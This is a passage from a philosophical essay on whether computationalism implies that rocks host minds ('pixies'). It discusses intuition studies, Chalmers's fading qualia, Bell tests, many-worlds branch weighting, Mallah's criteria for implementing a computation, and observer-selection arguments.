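| 3 | fish, flies, foetuses, sleepwalkers | unsure |
| 4 | trees, jellyfish, bacteria, people in dreamless sleep | not conscious, with a little room for doubt |
| 5 | rocks, raindrops, radiators | certainly not conscious |

People disagree about where consciousness stops, but they usually rank things in the same order. Someone who thinks that plants are conscious but fish are not would surprise us. People can also give reasons for their judgements, such as that a rock does not move on its own, pursue goals or learn from the past. But if we ask why learning is a sign of consciousness, the usual answer is that the things we consider conscious tend to learn. The judgements support one another, but as a whole they have little independent support.

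Roelofs and Buchanan say that how we should treat a conflict between this pattern and a theory depends on what explains the pattern. An explanation vindicates a judgement if it has to mention what the judgement is about. We can't explain how people see tables without mentioning the light that comes from tables, so we keep trusting our eyes. An explanation debunks a judgement if it can leave out what the judgement is about. For example, someone may see a pink elephant because he hasn't slept for three days, and that explanation doesn't involve an elephant. Some explanations fall between these two kinds, showing that a faculty is reliable only in certain conditions or that it detects something slightly different from what it seems to detect.

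We can resolve the conflict between the theory and the intuition in four ways. We can reject the theory, reject the intuition, change the theory until it fits the intuition better, or reinterpret the intuition until it fits the theory.

Tononi rejected the intuition in his reply to Aaronson. He argued that people once had a strong intuition that the earth stands still, and that intuitions about consciousness are even less reliable because people disagree about cases such as unresponsive patients. The short argument for accepting pixies follows the same reasoning.

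Roelofs and Buchanan think this goes too far. The judgement that a rock feels nothing comes from the same faculty that tells us what other people feel. If a friend falls over, cries and has a bleeding leg, I am sure that she is in pain, because I am sure that people who cry after a fall are usually in pain. But I am about equally sure that toasters feel nothing. If I reject the judgement about toasters because it is only intuition, I have no obvious right to keep the one about my friend. It doesn't help to say that I should assist her just in case, because I have to be able to dismiss some possibilities as too unlikely to act on. For example, my table might be in agony until somebody paints it red, but I don't paint it.

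One of the two authors favours changing the theory so that particles, people and animals are conscious but rocks are not. That change doesn't help someone who accepts that there is a human mind in every rock.

Roelofs and Buchanan both accept a reinterpretation of the intuition. They argue that we can intuitively detect only the kinds of experience we know from our own case, such as pain, desire and attention, and that we have no separate sense for consciousness as such. We judge that something is conscious only because we first detect a particular experience in it. If an electron has an experience utterly unlike ours, we won't notice it, and we will conclude that the electron feels nothing. From this they infer an "Asymmetry Principle", that our intuitions that something is conscious are generally reliable, while our intuitions that something is not conscious are generally unreliable.

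This does not help the defender of pixies, even though the judgement about the rock is negative, because pixies' experiences are familiar ones, such as those of pain, picnics and examinations. Roelofs and Buchanan add in a footnote that, for *familiar* kinds of experience, their two claims imply that our intuitions are reliable both when they attribute experience and when they deny it. They reinterpret the Great Chain of Being as a ranking of things by how likely they are to have experiences like ours, with rocks at the bottom. Their account therefore counts against panpanpsychism, although it protects panpsychism from intuitive objections.

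A computationalist can repair the defence, but she has to go beyond Roelofs and Buchanan. We recognise familiar experiences by their outward signs, as when we detect a friend's pain because it helps to cause her crying. A pixie's pain doesn't make the rock do anything that would look to us like pain. Our ability to recognise experiences seems to be reliable for minds that control the bodies we are watching and to miss all others. For example, some surgical patients have been awake but paralysed by a drug. The people around them saw no sign of distress, but that was poor evidence that they felt none.

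This claim is much better than the claim that intuition about consciousness is unreliable, because it lets us keep trusting our judgements about friends and dogs while giving a reason to set aside our judgement about pixies. Its weakness is that we can learn about the paralysed patient in other ways, such as by asking her afterwards, but we cannot ask a pixie.

### Experiments on who has experiences

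If this repair is right, people's judgements about experience should depend heavily on behaviour, and some experiments suggest that they do. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published early experiments of this kind in 2008. *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by the philosophers Sytsma and Machery, describes and criticises them.

Knobe and Prinz asked people to rate sentences about a company, Acme Corp., on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states such as beliefs and intentions to the company, and each averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while the five that attributed felt states, such as joy or pain, each averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In another experiment, the claim that Acme regrets its decision scored 6.1, but the claim that Acme is *feeling* regret scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the concept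 of phenomenal consciousness, and that they withhold it from companies because of what companies are physically made of.

Sytsma and Machery suspected that people were thinking about what companies can do. They gave the same ten sentences to 51 people and found a similar gap. They then gave 22 other people sentences about ordinary behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. This gap was about as large, but people can know that companies don't eat burritos without having a concept of phenomenal consciousness. The wording of the original sentences was also faulty, because "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" has an ending that "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" lacks. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports that later studies with corrected designs did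 not reproduce the original result.

Another of Knobe and Prinz's findings bears more directly on minds in rocks. They described an enchanted chair that thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people get them wrong. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Presumably few of them would have said that an ordinary chair could feel either. They seem to have no deep objection to the idea that a piece of furniture has feelings, provided it acts as if it does.

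Sytsma and Machery's later paper *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009) tested whether ordinary people group experiences as philosophers do. Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as two clear examples of phenomenal consciousness, so anyone who shares their concept should attribute both or neither to Jimmy, a simple robot. Wyrwa describes the two stories used in the experiment. In one, a human or a robot has to find a red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gives the agent an electric shock, and the agent does not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did [the agent] see red?" or "Did [the agent] feel pain?" on a scale from 1 ("Clearly no") to 7 ("Clearly yes"). Philosophers denied that the robot had either experience, while other people said that it saw red but denied that it felt pain.

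Later studies have supported this result. Sytsma and Machery got it again when they prompted people to think more carefully. The XPhi Replicability Project, which repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, also found that laypeople were more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether the agent was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain", in case people had taken "seeing" to mean mere detection, and found the same pattern of answers.

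The meaning of the result is less clear. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that ordinary people connect experience with valence (whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant). Sytsma later preferred the explanation that people think of colours as in objects and pains as in bodies. Wyrwa thinks the studies do not show whether people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, because two examples are too few. A proper test would also include emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, as well as states that philosophers consider non-phenomenal. None of the published studies covers this whole range.

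The robot experiment weakens the idea that Bishop can appeal to one clear intuition, shared by everyone, about what is conscious. It doesn't support the claim that rocks have minds, since none of these studies tested intuitions about a mind that exists only under a mapping. Ordinary people did attribute an experience of red, Bishop's main example, to the robot, but the robot had found and moved a red box, and a rock does nothing similar.

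Disagreement alone would not prove that an intuition is unreliable. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* gives a more useful test, that an intuition is unreliable if it depends on factors irrelevant to the question. A bad mood, for instance, may change a person's judgement about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. *Zombie Intuitions* reports experiments in which judgements about a "philosophical zombie", a being just like a person but without experience, shifted when the description called it a "duplicate" instead. The word "pixie" might well have a similar effect because it brings fairies to mind. A reader who laughs at pixies in a rock might take "unobserved minds" more seriously. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to check one's reaction against a plainer description.

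In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe argues that when a thought experiment provokes opposite intuitions, the same people mostly have both. This seems true of the pixies. Many readers find it obvious both that a rock has no human pains and that branches of a program that never run can't affect what a robot feels. Bishop's argument uses the second intuition against the first. Saying only that intuitions are unreliable weakens both, including the second, which supports the mapping premise.

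### Evidence about minds that do nothing

The claim that our faculty cannot detect pixies can be stated exactly using the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the observation is that people find pixies absurd, the first hypothesis is that there are no pixies, and the second is that there are.

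Suppose that, in a world without pixies, the probability that people would find the idea absurd is 0.95. If we added pixies and changed nothing else, the probability would still be 0.95, because the pixies have no influence on rocks or on the brains of the people considering them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. By Bayes's theorem, we update our odds by multiplying them by this ratio, so they don't change. The woman who began with a credence of 0.56 needed a ratio of about 24 to lower it to 0.05, so her sense of absurdity doesn't justify the drop.

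This removes evidence against pixies without adding any for them. Someone whose credence in them was 0.01 before she considered her intuition should still be at 0.01 afterwards.

The calculation assumes that pixies could be connected with our judgements only by causing them, but a judgement can be reliable without being caused by what it is about. A mathematician's sense that a large number is not prime can be good evidence, even though numbers don't act on anybody's brain, because it reflects sound reasoning about numbers. Our reaction to the rock might similarly reflect a sound grasp of what a mind requires, for example that its states must affect one another in certain ways. In that case the ratio is greater than 1. But then we should be able to state the requirement and examine it. It then becomes an objection to the mapping premise, such as Chalmers's or Chrisley's, and we no longer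 need the intuition.

### Fading and dancing qualia

The strongest objection to the whole reply is that computationalists rely on judgements of absurdity themselves. Chalmers's case for computationalism is the clearest example. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, quoted by Bishop, which says that if a system is conscious, any system with "the same fine-grained functional organization" has exactly the same kind of experience. A brain's functional organization is the pattern of causal relations among its parts, in enough detail to fix how the brain would behave. On this principle, a computer that reproduced the pattern would have the same experiences. Chalmers supports the principle with two thought experiments about qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

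The first is called fading qualia. Suppose that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of a person's brain would feel nothing. We can imagine replacing the person's neurons with chips one at a time, each chip responding to its neighbours just as the old neuron did, until no experience is left. The experience either vanishes all at once when we replace a particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or fades gradually. If it fades, there is a stage halfway through at which the subject, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only a faint pink experience where he once had a vivid red one. But Joe's brain is organized as before, so he still says, and apparently believes, that he is seeing vivid red. He reasons normally and pays attention to his experiences, yet he is wrong about nearly all of them. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the view that Joe's experience does not fade.

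The dancing qualia argument concerns copies that have different experiences rather than none. Suppose the silicon version would experience blue where the original experiences red. Somewhere in the series of replacements, there must be two brains that differ in only a small region but have noticeably different experiences. We can then give one person both versions of that region, one made of neurons and one of chips, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth makes his experience alternate between red and blue. But the organization stays the same throughout, so he cannot notice the change and says that nothing has happened.

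Chalmers allows that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible but argues that it is unreasonable to believe they would occur. His arguments are therefore reductios of the same kind as Bishop's. Bishop also uses a gradual replacement argument, against computationalism. If a sense of absurdity can't refute computationalism because it leads to pixies, it is hard to see how it can refute the theory that leads to Joe's fading qualia.

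The likelihood ratio makes the difficulty worse. By construction, Joe and everyone who meets him say the same things whether or not his experience has faded. We would therefore find faded qualia absurd whether or not silicon brains had them. If this reasoning shows that our sense of absurdity isn't evidence against pixies, it seems to show that it isn't evidence for organizational invariance either. The computationalist would then lose one of her best reasons for the 0.7 credence that was supposed to make pixies credible.

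She might try to draw a principled line between the two judgements with the Asymmetry Principle, because the judgement that Joe has the experiences he reports is positive and the judgement about the rock is negative. But we make the positive judgement because of Joe's behaviour, and someone who doubts that silicon can feel anything will say that behaviour misleads us in this very case.

She could also defend computationalism on other grounds. Putnam argued for it from the variety of creatures that can be in pain, and cognitive scientists have had some success in explaining perception and reasoning as computation. Both support the view, but they mainly concern what minds do. To show that computation is enough for *felt* experience, she would still need an argument like Chalmers's.

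It is better to compare what each consequence would require us to give up. Joe's case would break the connection between what a rational person feels and what he believes he feels. We each have some evidence for this connection from our own case, and it seems close to the centre of our idea of a conscious, thinking being. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but brain damage has impaired their judgement, while Joe's is unimpaired. A pixie would keep the connection intact. If a mind in a rock seems to itself to be at a picnic, it believes that it is at a picnic, and its experience is just as it takes it to be. Its experience has no connection with the rock's surroundings, but we know from dreaming that experience can occur without much of that connection.

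This gives the computationalist a reason to trust the judgement about Joe more than the judgement about the rock. It also answers the point about likelihood, because she is no longer treating her reaction to Joe as a detector. She is extending a general connection from known cases to an unknown one, as we all do when we attribute feelings to other people. An opponent can reply that her known cases all involve living brains, and that extending the connection to chips assumes what Chalmers wanted to prove. He can add that every mind we know of also belongs to a creature whose brain helps to control its behaviour, even if dreaming temporarily suspends most of that control. Pixies break this connection completely. The two judgements do differ, but only in degree.

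Even if the computationalist may rely on her judgement about Joe, it does not establish that a rock has a mind. Each chip in Chalmers's story would respond to any signal as the old neuron would have, including signals that never arrive. The argument supports the claim that experience stays the same as long as this whole pattern of responses does, and a rock does not have the pattern. To extend the conclusion to the rock, she must also accept that removing the unused responses makes no difference to experience. Bishop adds this step, and it again depends on judging that no small change could matter. Such judgements are unreliable. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something less than a heap, yet if we keep removing grains the heap disappears. A computationalist who trusts her judgement about every small step but ignores it about the rock needs a reason to think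 that this series is different from the heap.

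## Whether quantum mechanics is a fair comparison

In summarizing the case for accepting the pixies, Disagreeable Me points out that quantum mechanics does not seem sensible either, and we believe it. This comparison can support the modest conclusion that a true theory can seem absurd, so absurdity alone does not refute a theory. It can also support the stronger conclusion that pixies deserve the tolerance physicists give to quantum mechanics, but only if the pixies share whatever persuaded physicists to accept that theory.

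Quantum mechanics shows that an idea can seem absurd and still be true, but this gives a computationalist little help, because one example doesn't show how often such ideas are true. We remember the absurd ideas that turned out to be true and forget most of the others. Perpetual motion machines also struck physicists as absurd, and nobody has built one.

### Goff's appeal to physics

The philosopher Philip Goff has used the comparison to defend ordinary panpsychism. In his Aeon essay "Panpsychism is crazy, but it's also most probably true", he writes that people mainly object to panpsychism because it seems crazy, and he answers that many accepted scientific theories are also "crazily counter to common sense". His examples include Einstein's claim that time slows down at high speeds and the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, on which a particle has a definite position only when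 someone measures it.

This is the modest use of the comparison. In *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017), Goff adds that common sense should have little sway against a view provided that it "pulls its weight theoretically", and he tries to show that panpsychism does. He argues that we know brains involve consciousness and know nothing about what other matter is like in itself, so the simplest hypothesis is that other matter involves consciousness too. He compares this with the case for special relativity, the most elegant explanation of Michelson and Morley's finding that the speed of light is the same in every frame of reference.

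The comparison with relativity is more ambitious and less convincing. Special relativity also implies that moving clocks run slow by a definite amount, which physicists have since measured, but panpsychism has yielded no such prediction. Goff does at least offer panpsychism as an explanation. Pixies explain nothing, so they fail his condition, and his defence of panpsychism does not extend to them.

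### What a Bell test rules out

Physicists accepted the oddness of quantum mechanics because experiments went against the alternative, not because they had learned to distrust common sense. The clearest experiments test local realism, the view that objects have their properties whether or not anyone measures them and that no influence travels faster than light. Most people take both ideas for granted.

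In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that local realism limits how closely the results of distant measurements can agree. A later version of his argument, by Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, can be described as a game. Two boxes, A and B, are far apart. In each round, each box receives a random 0 or 1 and must answer +1 or −1 before any signal could arrive from the other box. If both boxes received a 1, they win if their answers differ. Otherwise, they win if their answers match.

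If local realism is true, each box has a definite answer ready for each input, 0 or 1, in every round. For the boxes to win whatever the inputs are, A's answer to 0 must match both of B's answers, so B's two answers must be the same. A's answer to 1 must match B's answer to 0, so it must also match B's answer to 1. But the rules require A's and B's answers to 1 to differ. No set of prepared answers can therefore win in more than three of the four cases, so the boxes' expected win rate over many rounds is at most 75 per cent. This limit holds even if the answers change from round to round or follow a plan set beforehand.

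Physicists usually express the result as a quantity S. They multiply the two answers in each round, average the products for each pair of inputs, add the averages for the three pairs in which the answers should match, and subtract the average for the fourth. Local realism implies that S is at most 2, but quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, about 2.83, if each box contains one of two entangled particles, which share a single quantum state.

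Many experiments had found values above 2, but each left a loophole. In some, the boxes were close enough for a signal to pass between them in time. In others, the detectors missed many particles, so the physicists had to assume that the ones they caught were typical. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) closed both loopholes in one experiment, reported in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*.

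Their "boxes" were two laboratories in Delft, 1,280 metres apart, each with a single electron held in a flaw in a diamond. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. A random number generator chose how to measure each electron, and the equipment finished the measurement with about 90 nanoseconds to spare. Each electron also emitted a photon, which travelled to a third laboratory between the other two. A round counted only when detectors there registered the right pair of photons, which showed that the electrons were entangled. This happened only a few times an hour, but it let the team include every valid round, without leaving out any in which a detector had failed.

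The team collected 245 rounds in 220 hours. Of these, 196 were wins, or 80 per cent, and S was 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The team had expected about 2.30 from tests of their equipment. They calculated that a local realist world would produce a violation at least this large with a probability of no more than 0.039, even if the boxes' behaviour could depend on earlier rounds.

That probability is not tiny, but other results support the finding. Hensen, Kalb and colleagues (2016), in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond*, report a second run of 300 rounds, in which S was 2.35. That run alone was weaker evidence, with a corresponding probability of 0.061. Together, the two runs gave an S of 2.38 and a probability of between 0.008 and 0.017, depending on how they are combined. Within three months of the first experiment, two other groups also found violations,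 using photons instead of electrons.

The experiments rule out the natural explanation that each electron carries its answers with it and no influence passes between electrons faster than light, but they don't rule out every local theory. Hensen and colleagues point out that nobody can prove when a random number came into existence, so someone could claim that events in the distant past fixed both the numbers and the answers. Their conclusion also assumes that a result is final once the electronics have recorded it.

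### Why pixies have not earned the same tolerance

Bell tests are only part of the evidence for quantum mechanics. The theory also explains the colours of light that atoms emit, the bonds between atoms and the behaviour of semiconductors, and it does so with the same mathematics that predicts entanglement, so one cannot remove entanglement and keep the rest. The successes of computationalism, by contrast, do not depend on the premise that a suitable mapping is enough for implementation. A psychologist who explains vision as computation could reject that premise without changing any of her explanations.

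Bell tests also measure the strange consequence itself. If S had stayed at or below 2 in repeated good experiments, physicists would have had reason to keep local realism and doubt quantum mechanics. No measurement could count for or against pixies in this way, because they make no difference to what a rock does. Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, argues that panpsychism is not a scientific hypothesis but doesn't conflict with science. The same seems true of pixies. People can believe in them without contradicting physics, but they can't claim the kind of support that experiments gave entanglement.

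Physicists can also explain why the world looks ordinary if quantum mechanics is true. Large objects constantly interact with air and light, which hides the effects that appear in isolated electrons. Our common sense developed among large objects, so we should expect it to fail for small ones. Pixies are also compatible with what we observe, but believing in them gives us no rule about which experiences to expect. "Disagreeable Me" objects that most experiences would then belong to pixies, which makes it puzzling that ours should tell us anything about the world.

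The two cases differ most in their alternatives. Local realism was a serious rival to quantum mechanics until experiments provided evidence against it. The rival to accepting pixies is a computationalism with stricter conditions on implementation, and no experiment has provided evidence against that. A defender of pixies can reply that this rival is odd too, since it lets unused parts of a machine affect what the machine feels. If that is worse than minds in rocks, she has a reason to prefer the pixies. But her argument then depends on the flaws in the stricter conditions, and the comparison with quantum mechanics adds nothing to it.

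Jacques Mallah, a medical physicist who defends computationalism, uses the comparison with physics to answer some objections, but not the one about rocks. In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), he writes that any theory is likely to have some counterintuitive implications, which physicists have long been used to. He therefore isn't worried by arguments that a particular computer merely seems unable to be conscious. But he calls the argument about rocks "much more serious". If almost any object performs any computation, he reasons, then performing a computation is not a meaningful feature of an object and cannot be what makes it conscious.

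### The many-worlds interpretation

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a better parallel for pixies. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible arrangement of the system, and Schrödinger's equation determines how the wavefunction changes. Suppose a physicist measures an electron whose spin is in a combination of "up" and "down". If the equation applies to everything, the detector and the physicist end up in a combination as well. She sees the detector display "up" in one part and "down" in the other. Textbooks usually add a collapse, in which every part except one disappears. In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed leaving the collapse out. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which developed from his proposal, both parts are real and each contains a physicist. Physicists call these parts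 branches.

Defenders of many worlds thus accept an enormous number of things they can't observe, because a successful theory seems to imply them. Hewitt-Horsman (2008), in *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation*, defends a modern version as the best interpretation available. This version also escapes Bell's argument without faster-than-light influences, because it denies that each measurement has a single result. A computationalist might similarly defend pixies, even though she did not want them, because her theory requires them.

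However, the many-worlds interpretation is less widely accepted than quantum mechanics itself. Other physicists prefer to keep the collapse, or to add particles with definite positions that the wavefunction guides, and a 2025 Nature survey found physicists still deeply divided over interpretations. They agree about the value of S but not about what it means. So even a perfect parallel with many worlds wouldn't settle whether to accept the pixies.

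### Which branches count, and for how much

Many-worlds theorists face a problem like the one about rocks. Mathematically, one can divide a wavefunction into parts in infinitely many ways. One division gives a part in which the physicist sees "up" and another in which she sees "down". Another gives two parts that each blend the two outcomes. If every possible division produced a set of worlds, we would have no more reason to believe in the familiar ones than to prefer one mapping of a rock over another.

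Defenders use decoherence to explain why the familiar division is special. Light and air bounce off the display differently depending on whether it shows "up" or "down", so within a tiny fraction of a second countless particles carry a record of the result. After that, the two parts have practically no effect on each other. The blends don't have this independence, and no lasting records correspond to them. A physical process therefore singles out the branches, and it would occur whether or not anyone described the wavefunction that way. The process is never quite complete, and Mallah notes that this leaves no exact fact about where one branch ends and another begins. But he agrees that decoherence helps to explain how ordinary behaviour and memories can arise.

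The branches also need weights. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is proportional to its squared amplitude. Suppose the squared amplitudes are 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", and a physicist measures a hundred electrons prepared in this way. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and in most of them about half the results are "up". A many-worlds theorist who counted every sequence equally would therefore predict about 50 "ups", but real experiments would give about 90, as the Born rule predicts.

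Simon Saunders, a defender of many worlds, argues that the Born rule fits the vagueness of branches. If we divide a branch with a squared amplitude of 0.9 into parts of 0.5 and 0.4, we have two branches instead of one, but the total is still 0.9. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person who knew she was about to branch would have to use the Born rule to make decisions. A theorem that Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 also supports the rule, provided that the probability of a result does not depend on which other results accompany it.

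Mallah thinks that none of these arguments succeeds. He objects to Saunders that other rules, such as one that gives every distinct kind of observation the same probability, also don't depend on how finely we divide the branches. The argument from vagueness doesn't exclude that rule, though experiments do. He thinks the other two arguments assume something close to their conclusions. Hewitt-Horsman disagrees, and claims that the objection about probability fails. Both sides accept that many-worlds theorists must explain which branches count and how much. A computationalist who accepts minds in rocks must explain the same thing about mappings.

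### Mallah's test for mappings

Something in the rock itself would have to favour some mappings over others to do for mappings what decoherence does for branches. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes conditions that could play this role. He begins with Chalmers's requirement that the object would also have made the right transitions if it had been in states it never enters.

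Chalmers showed that the requirement is too weak by itself, because a clock combined with a dial can satisfy it for any computation. Each dial setting stands for a different starting state, the clock supplies a new physical state at every step, and the mapping lists what the automaton would do next from each starting state. Chalmers therefore divided the computation's state into many substates, like the separate bits in a computer's memory, and required each to depend on a different region of space.

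Mallah uses a weighing scale to show that this isn't enough. Suppose each weight is twice as heavy as the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 grams and so on) and has its own place on the scale. The presence or absence of each weight stands for one digit of a binary number. Since every combination has a different total, the position of the pointer shows which weights are there. We can label each position "prime" or "not prime", and the scale then seems to test whether numbers are prime. The mapping can even treat some missing weights as 1s, so that an empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime.

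The scale only adds up weights, and whoever labels the positions has to do the rest. Mallah excludes such cases with two rules about information:

- The physical state that a mapping uses for a substate must not reveal the earlier substates that produced it, except as far as the value of the substate reveals them.
- It must not reveal the values of the other substates at the same time.

The scale breaks the first rule because its pointer shows every digit of the number. A computer that really tests for primes can output the same voltage for 17 as for 19. It has discarded the difference between them, which is part of computing the answer.

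These rules also exclude the rock. Putnam's construction maps the rock's total state to the state of a supposed mind. The rock is in each total state at only one point in the run, so a total state that gives one bit of the mind also gives all the others. The rock therefore breaks the second rule, and it would also fail the requirement about transitions that never happen.

To resist Bishop's argument that removing a machine's unused responses would not change its experience, Mallah denies that a person would have to notice changes in his own consciousness. He imagines removing a brain piece by piece while supplying the remaining part with exactly the signals it would have received. Eventually the parts responsible for colour vision are gone, but the remaining part never registers a loss. If this is right, it also undermines Chalmers's fading qualia argument, and Mallah accepts that computationalism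 loses that support.

### Applying the test to many worlds

A wavefunction depends on the positions of all the particles together, so any two substates we find in it depend on the same thing. This might seem to make quantum mechanics fail Mallah's test as well, but Mallah looks at the structure of what the substates depend on. In a grid of lights with only one light on, for example, the light's row and column both depend on the whole grid, but shuffling the rows leaves the column unchanged. Mallah therefore counts the row and the column as independent.

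He treats the particles in a branch in the same way. Let Ψ be the wavefunction, x₁ and x₂ the positions of two particles, and B the state of the surroundings that identifies one branch. The average position of particle 1 in that branch is

X₁(t) = C(B) ∫∫ x₁ |Ψ(x₁, x₂, B, t)|² dx₁ dx₂,

where C(B) adjusts for the total weight of the branch. The formula for X₂ has x₂ in place of the first x₁. Shuffling the values of x₂ doesn't affect X₁, so the two averages count as separate substates. If something like a spring connects the particles, X₁ accelerates towards X₂ at a rate proportional to the distance between them, just as it would in classical physics. The branch then performs the computation that a classical pair of particles would perform. Mallah calls this mapping simplistic, since real branches are never completely separate, but he thinks a more careful one could work on the same principle.

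By these criteria, a brain in one branch and its counterpart in another can both implement minds, but a rock in either branch does not. A computationalist can therefore accept many worlds, with copies of herself in some of them, and still reject pixies. If she wants to accept pixies too, the parallel with decoherence works against her, because decoherence is meant to exclude most ways of dividing a wavefunction, and she excludes no mappings.

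### Counting computations

The other task is to give the minds weights. Mallah suggests counting how many times a system performs the computation that produces a given experience, but different mappings can easily pick out the same performance. He describes a machine whose switches can take any whole-number value from −n to n but only ever take the values −s and s. A mapping might include size s alone, or s along with any selection of the other nonzero sizes. For n = 10, that gives 2⁹ = 512 mappings, all of which pick out the computation. It would be strange to say that the machine performs it 512 times, and stranger to give a conscious machine 512 times the weight because it has such switches.

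One of Mallah's solutions is to count two performances separately only if each could be started in any state, whatever the state of the other. The 512 mappings then count as one. Mallah does not apply this rule to pixies, but it would help with counting them too. If two mappings use the same states of a rock to find the same mind, their performances could not be started independently, so they would count as one mind. This would reduce the number of copies, but the rock would still host at least one mind of every possible kind, and nothing would make any of them count for less than an ordinary mind.

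In quantum mechanics, this way of counting has the opposite fault, because it seems to give a branch the same number of minds whatever its amplitude, which could contradict the Born rule. Mallah's best-developed remedy applies when the number of minds is infinite. He approximates that number by dividing the wavefunction into pieces of equal squared amplitude, then shrinking the pieces. If each piece has a squared amplitude of 0.01, the "up" branch in the earlier example has 90 pieces and the "down" branch has 10, which matches the ratio found in experiments. He admits that someone could accuse him of choosing this method because it gives the right answer. He concludes that computationalism could be compatible with the Born rule, but not that the rule must follow from it. His later paper still treats the question of weights as open.

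An experiment could nevertheless show that Mallah's proposal fails. He writes that if computationalism and the wavefunction together implied the wrong probabilities, we would have to change our physics or give up computationalism. He uses his own observations to reject one way of counting observers. If the quantity of observers doubled at every branching, almost all of them would live as late as possible, and someone writing in 2007 should have been very surprised to find that it was only 2007.

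A weighting for pixies would need some similar check. We can't check the obvious proposal, which is to give less weight to minds that we can find only through a complicated mapping, because nobody can measure how often a rock's minds have one experience rather than another. The complexity of a mapping also depends partly on the language in which we write it down. A squared amplitude, by contrast, belongs to the physical state of a branch, and physicists knew from experiments that it gave the right probabilities long before Everett asked why.

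## Whether we would ourselves be minds in rocks

Disagreeable Me thought the pixies too absurd to accept, but his 2016 survey also gives an objection that does not depend on their seeming absurd. If Bishop is right, Disagreeable Me wrote, most conscious experience belongs to pixies, "and so we ourselves are almost certainly pixies." There would still be a real world, because something has to pass through the states, but we could say almost nothing about it. It might contain only two particles moving apart forever, since the growing distance between them is enough to provide a series of states that never repeats.

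In the argument below, an ordinary observer is one whose senses respond to its surroundings, such as a person or a working robot.

1. If pixies exist, far more pixies than ordinary observers have experiences like mine.
2. If nearly all the observers with experiences like mine are of one kind, I should be nearly certain that I am of that kind.
3. So if I believe in pixies, I should be nearly certain that I am one.
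4. A pixie's experiences tell it nothing about the world that contains its rock, because the mapping fixes its input in advance.
5. So if I believe in pixies, I should stop trusting what experience seems to have taught me about the real world, including physics and neuroscience.
6. My reasons for believing in computationalism, and so in pixies, came partly from physics and neuroscience.
7. So if I believe in pixies, I lose at least part of my reason for believing in them.

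The conclusion leaves open whether pixies exist, but it is a problem for anyone who recommends believing in them, because following that advice would weaken the case for it. Mike Smith told Disagreeable Me that he accepts computationalism only because it is useful for interpreting neuroscience and psychology. If he accepted pixies as Bishop describes them, he would have to conclude that the real world may contain no nervous systems.

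Premise 1 requires very few pixies. Suppose that there are 10¹⁰ human observers, and that each gram of the Earth hosts just one pixie with human-like experience. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so the proportion of observers who are not pixies is

10¹⁰ ÷ (10¹⁰ + 6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸,

or about 2 in 10¹⁸. Bishop's argument puts far more than one pixie in each gram. For humans merely to equal the pixies in number, there could be only one pixie for every 6 × 10¹⁷ grams, which is a piece of the Earth of about 100 cubic kilometres.

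### From a count to a credence

Premise 2 turns a count of observers into a credence. Suppose a hundred people wake in identical rooms, knowing that 99 of the doors are blue on the outside and one is red. Each of them should be 99 per cent sure that her own door is blue. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2017) states the general principle behind such reasoning, which is that, given some class of intelligent observers, we are equally likely to have been any of them. This "random-observer principle" has several other names, including "typicality" and "self-sampling".

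The random-observer principle can yield conclusions that nobody should draw. Carroll describes an example by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose biochemists convince us that there is a 50 per cent chance of life on Jupiter, and that any such life would by now include 10¹² intelligent Jovians. Humans make up about 1 per cent of the intelligent observers in the solar system if Jovians exist, and all of them if not. The principle therefore implies that we are about a hundred times as likely to be human if there are no Jovians, and that we should lower our credence in Jovians from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent without looking at Jupiter.

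Hartle and Srednicki concluded that a cosmological theory needs a second part, which specifies how likely we are to be each of the observers it describes. A believer in pixies could use this part to assign all the probability to ordinary observers. Carroll thinks this kind of move is cheating. It sorts observers by a fact they cannot check, and does so only because we prefer the answer.

He favours the statistician Radford Neal's proposal to apply the principle only to observers with exactly the same evidence as ours, including apparent memories. This solves the problem about Jupiter, because no Jovian has my evidence. But it makes the problem about pixies worse. At most a few ordinary observers have exactly my evidence, whereas according to Bishop's argument, every gram of rock contains a duplicate of my mind. If there is one ordinary me and one duplicate per gram, my chance of being the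 ordinary one is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁷.

### Boltzmann brains

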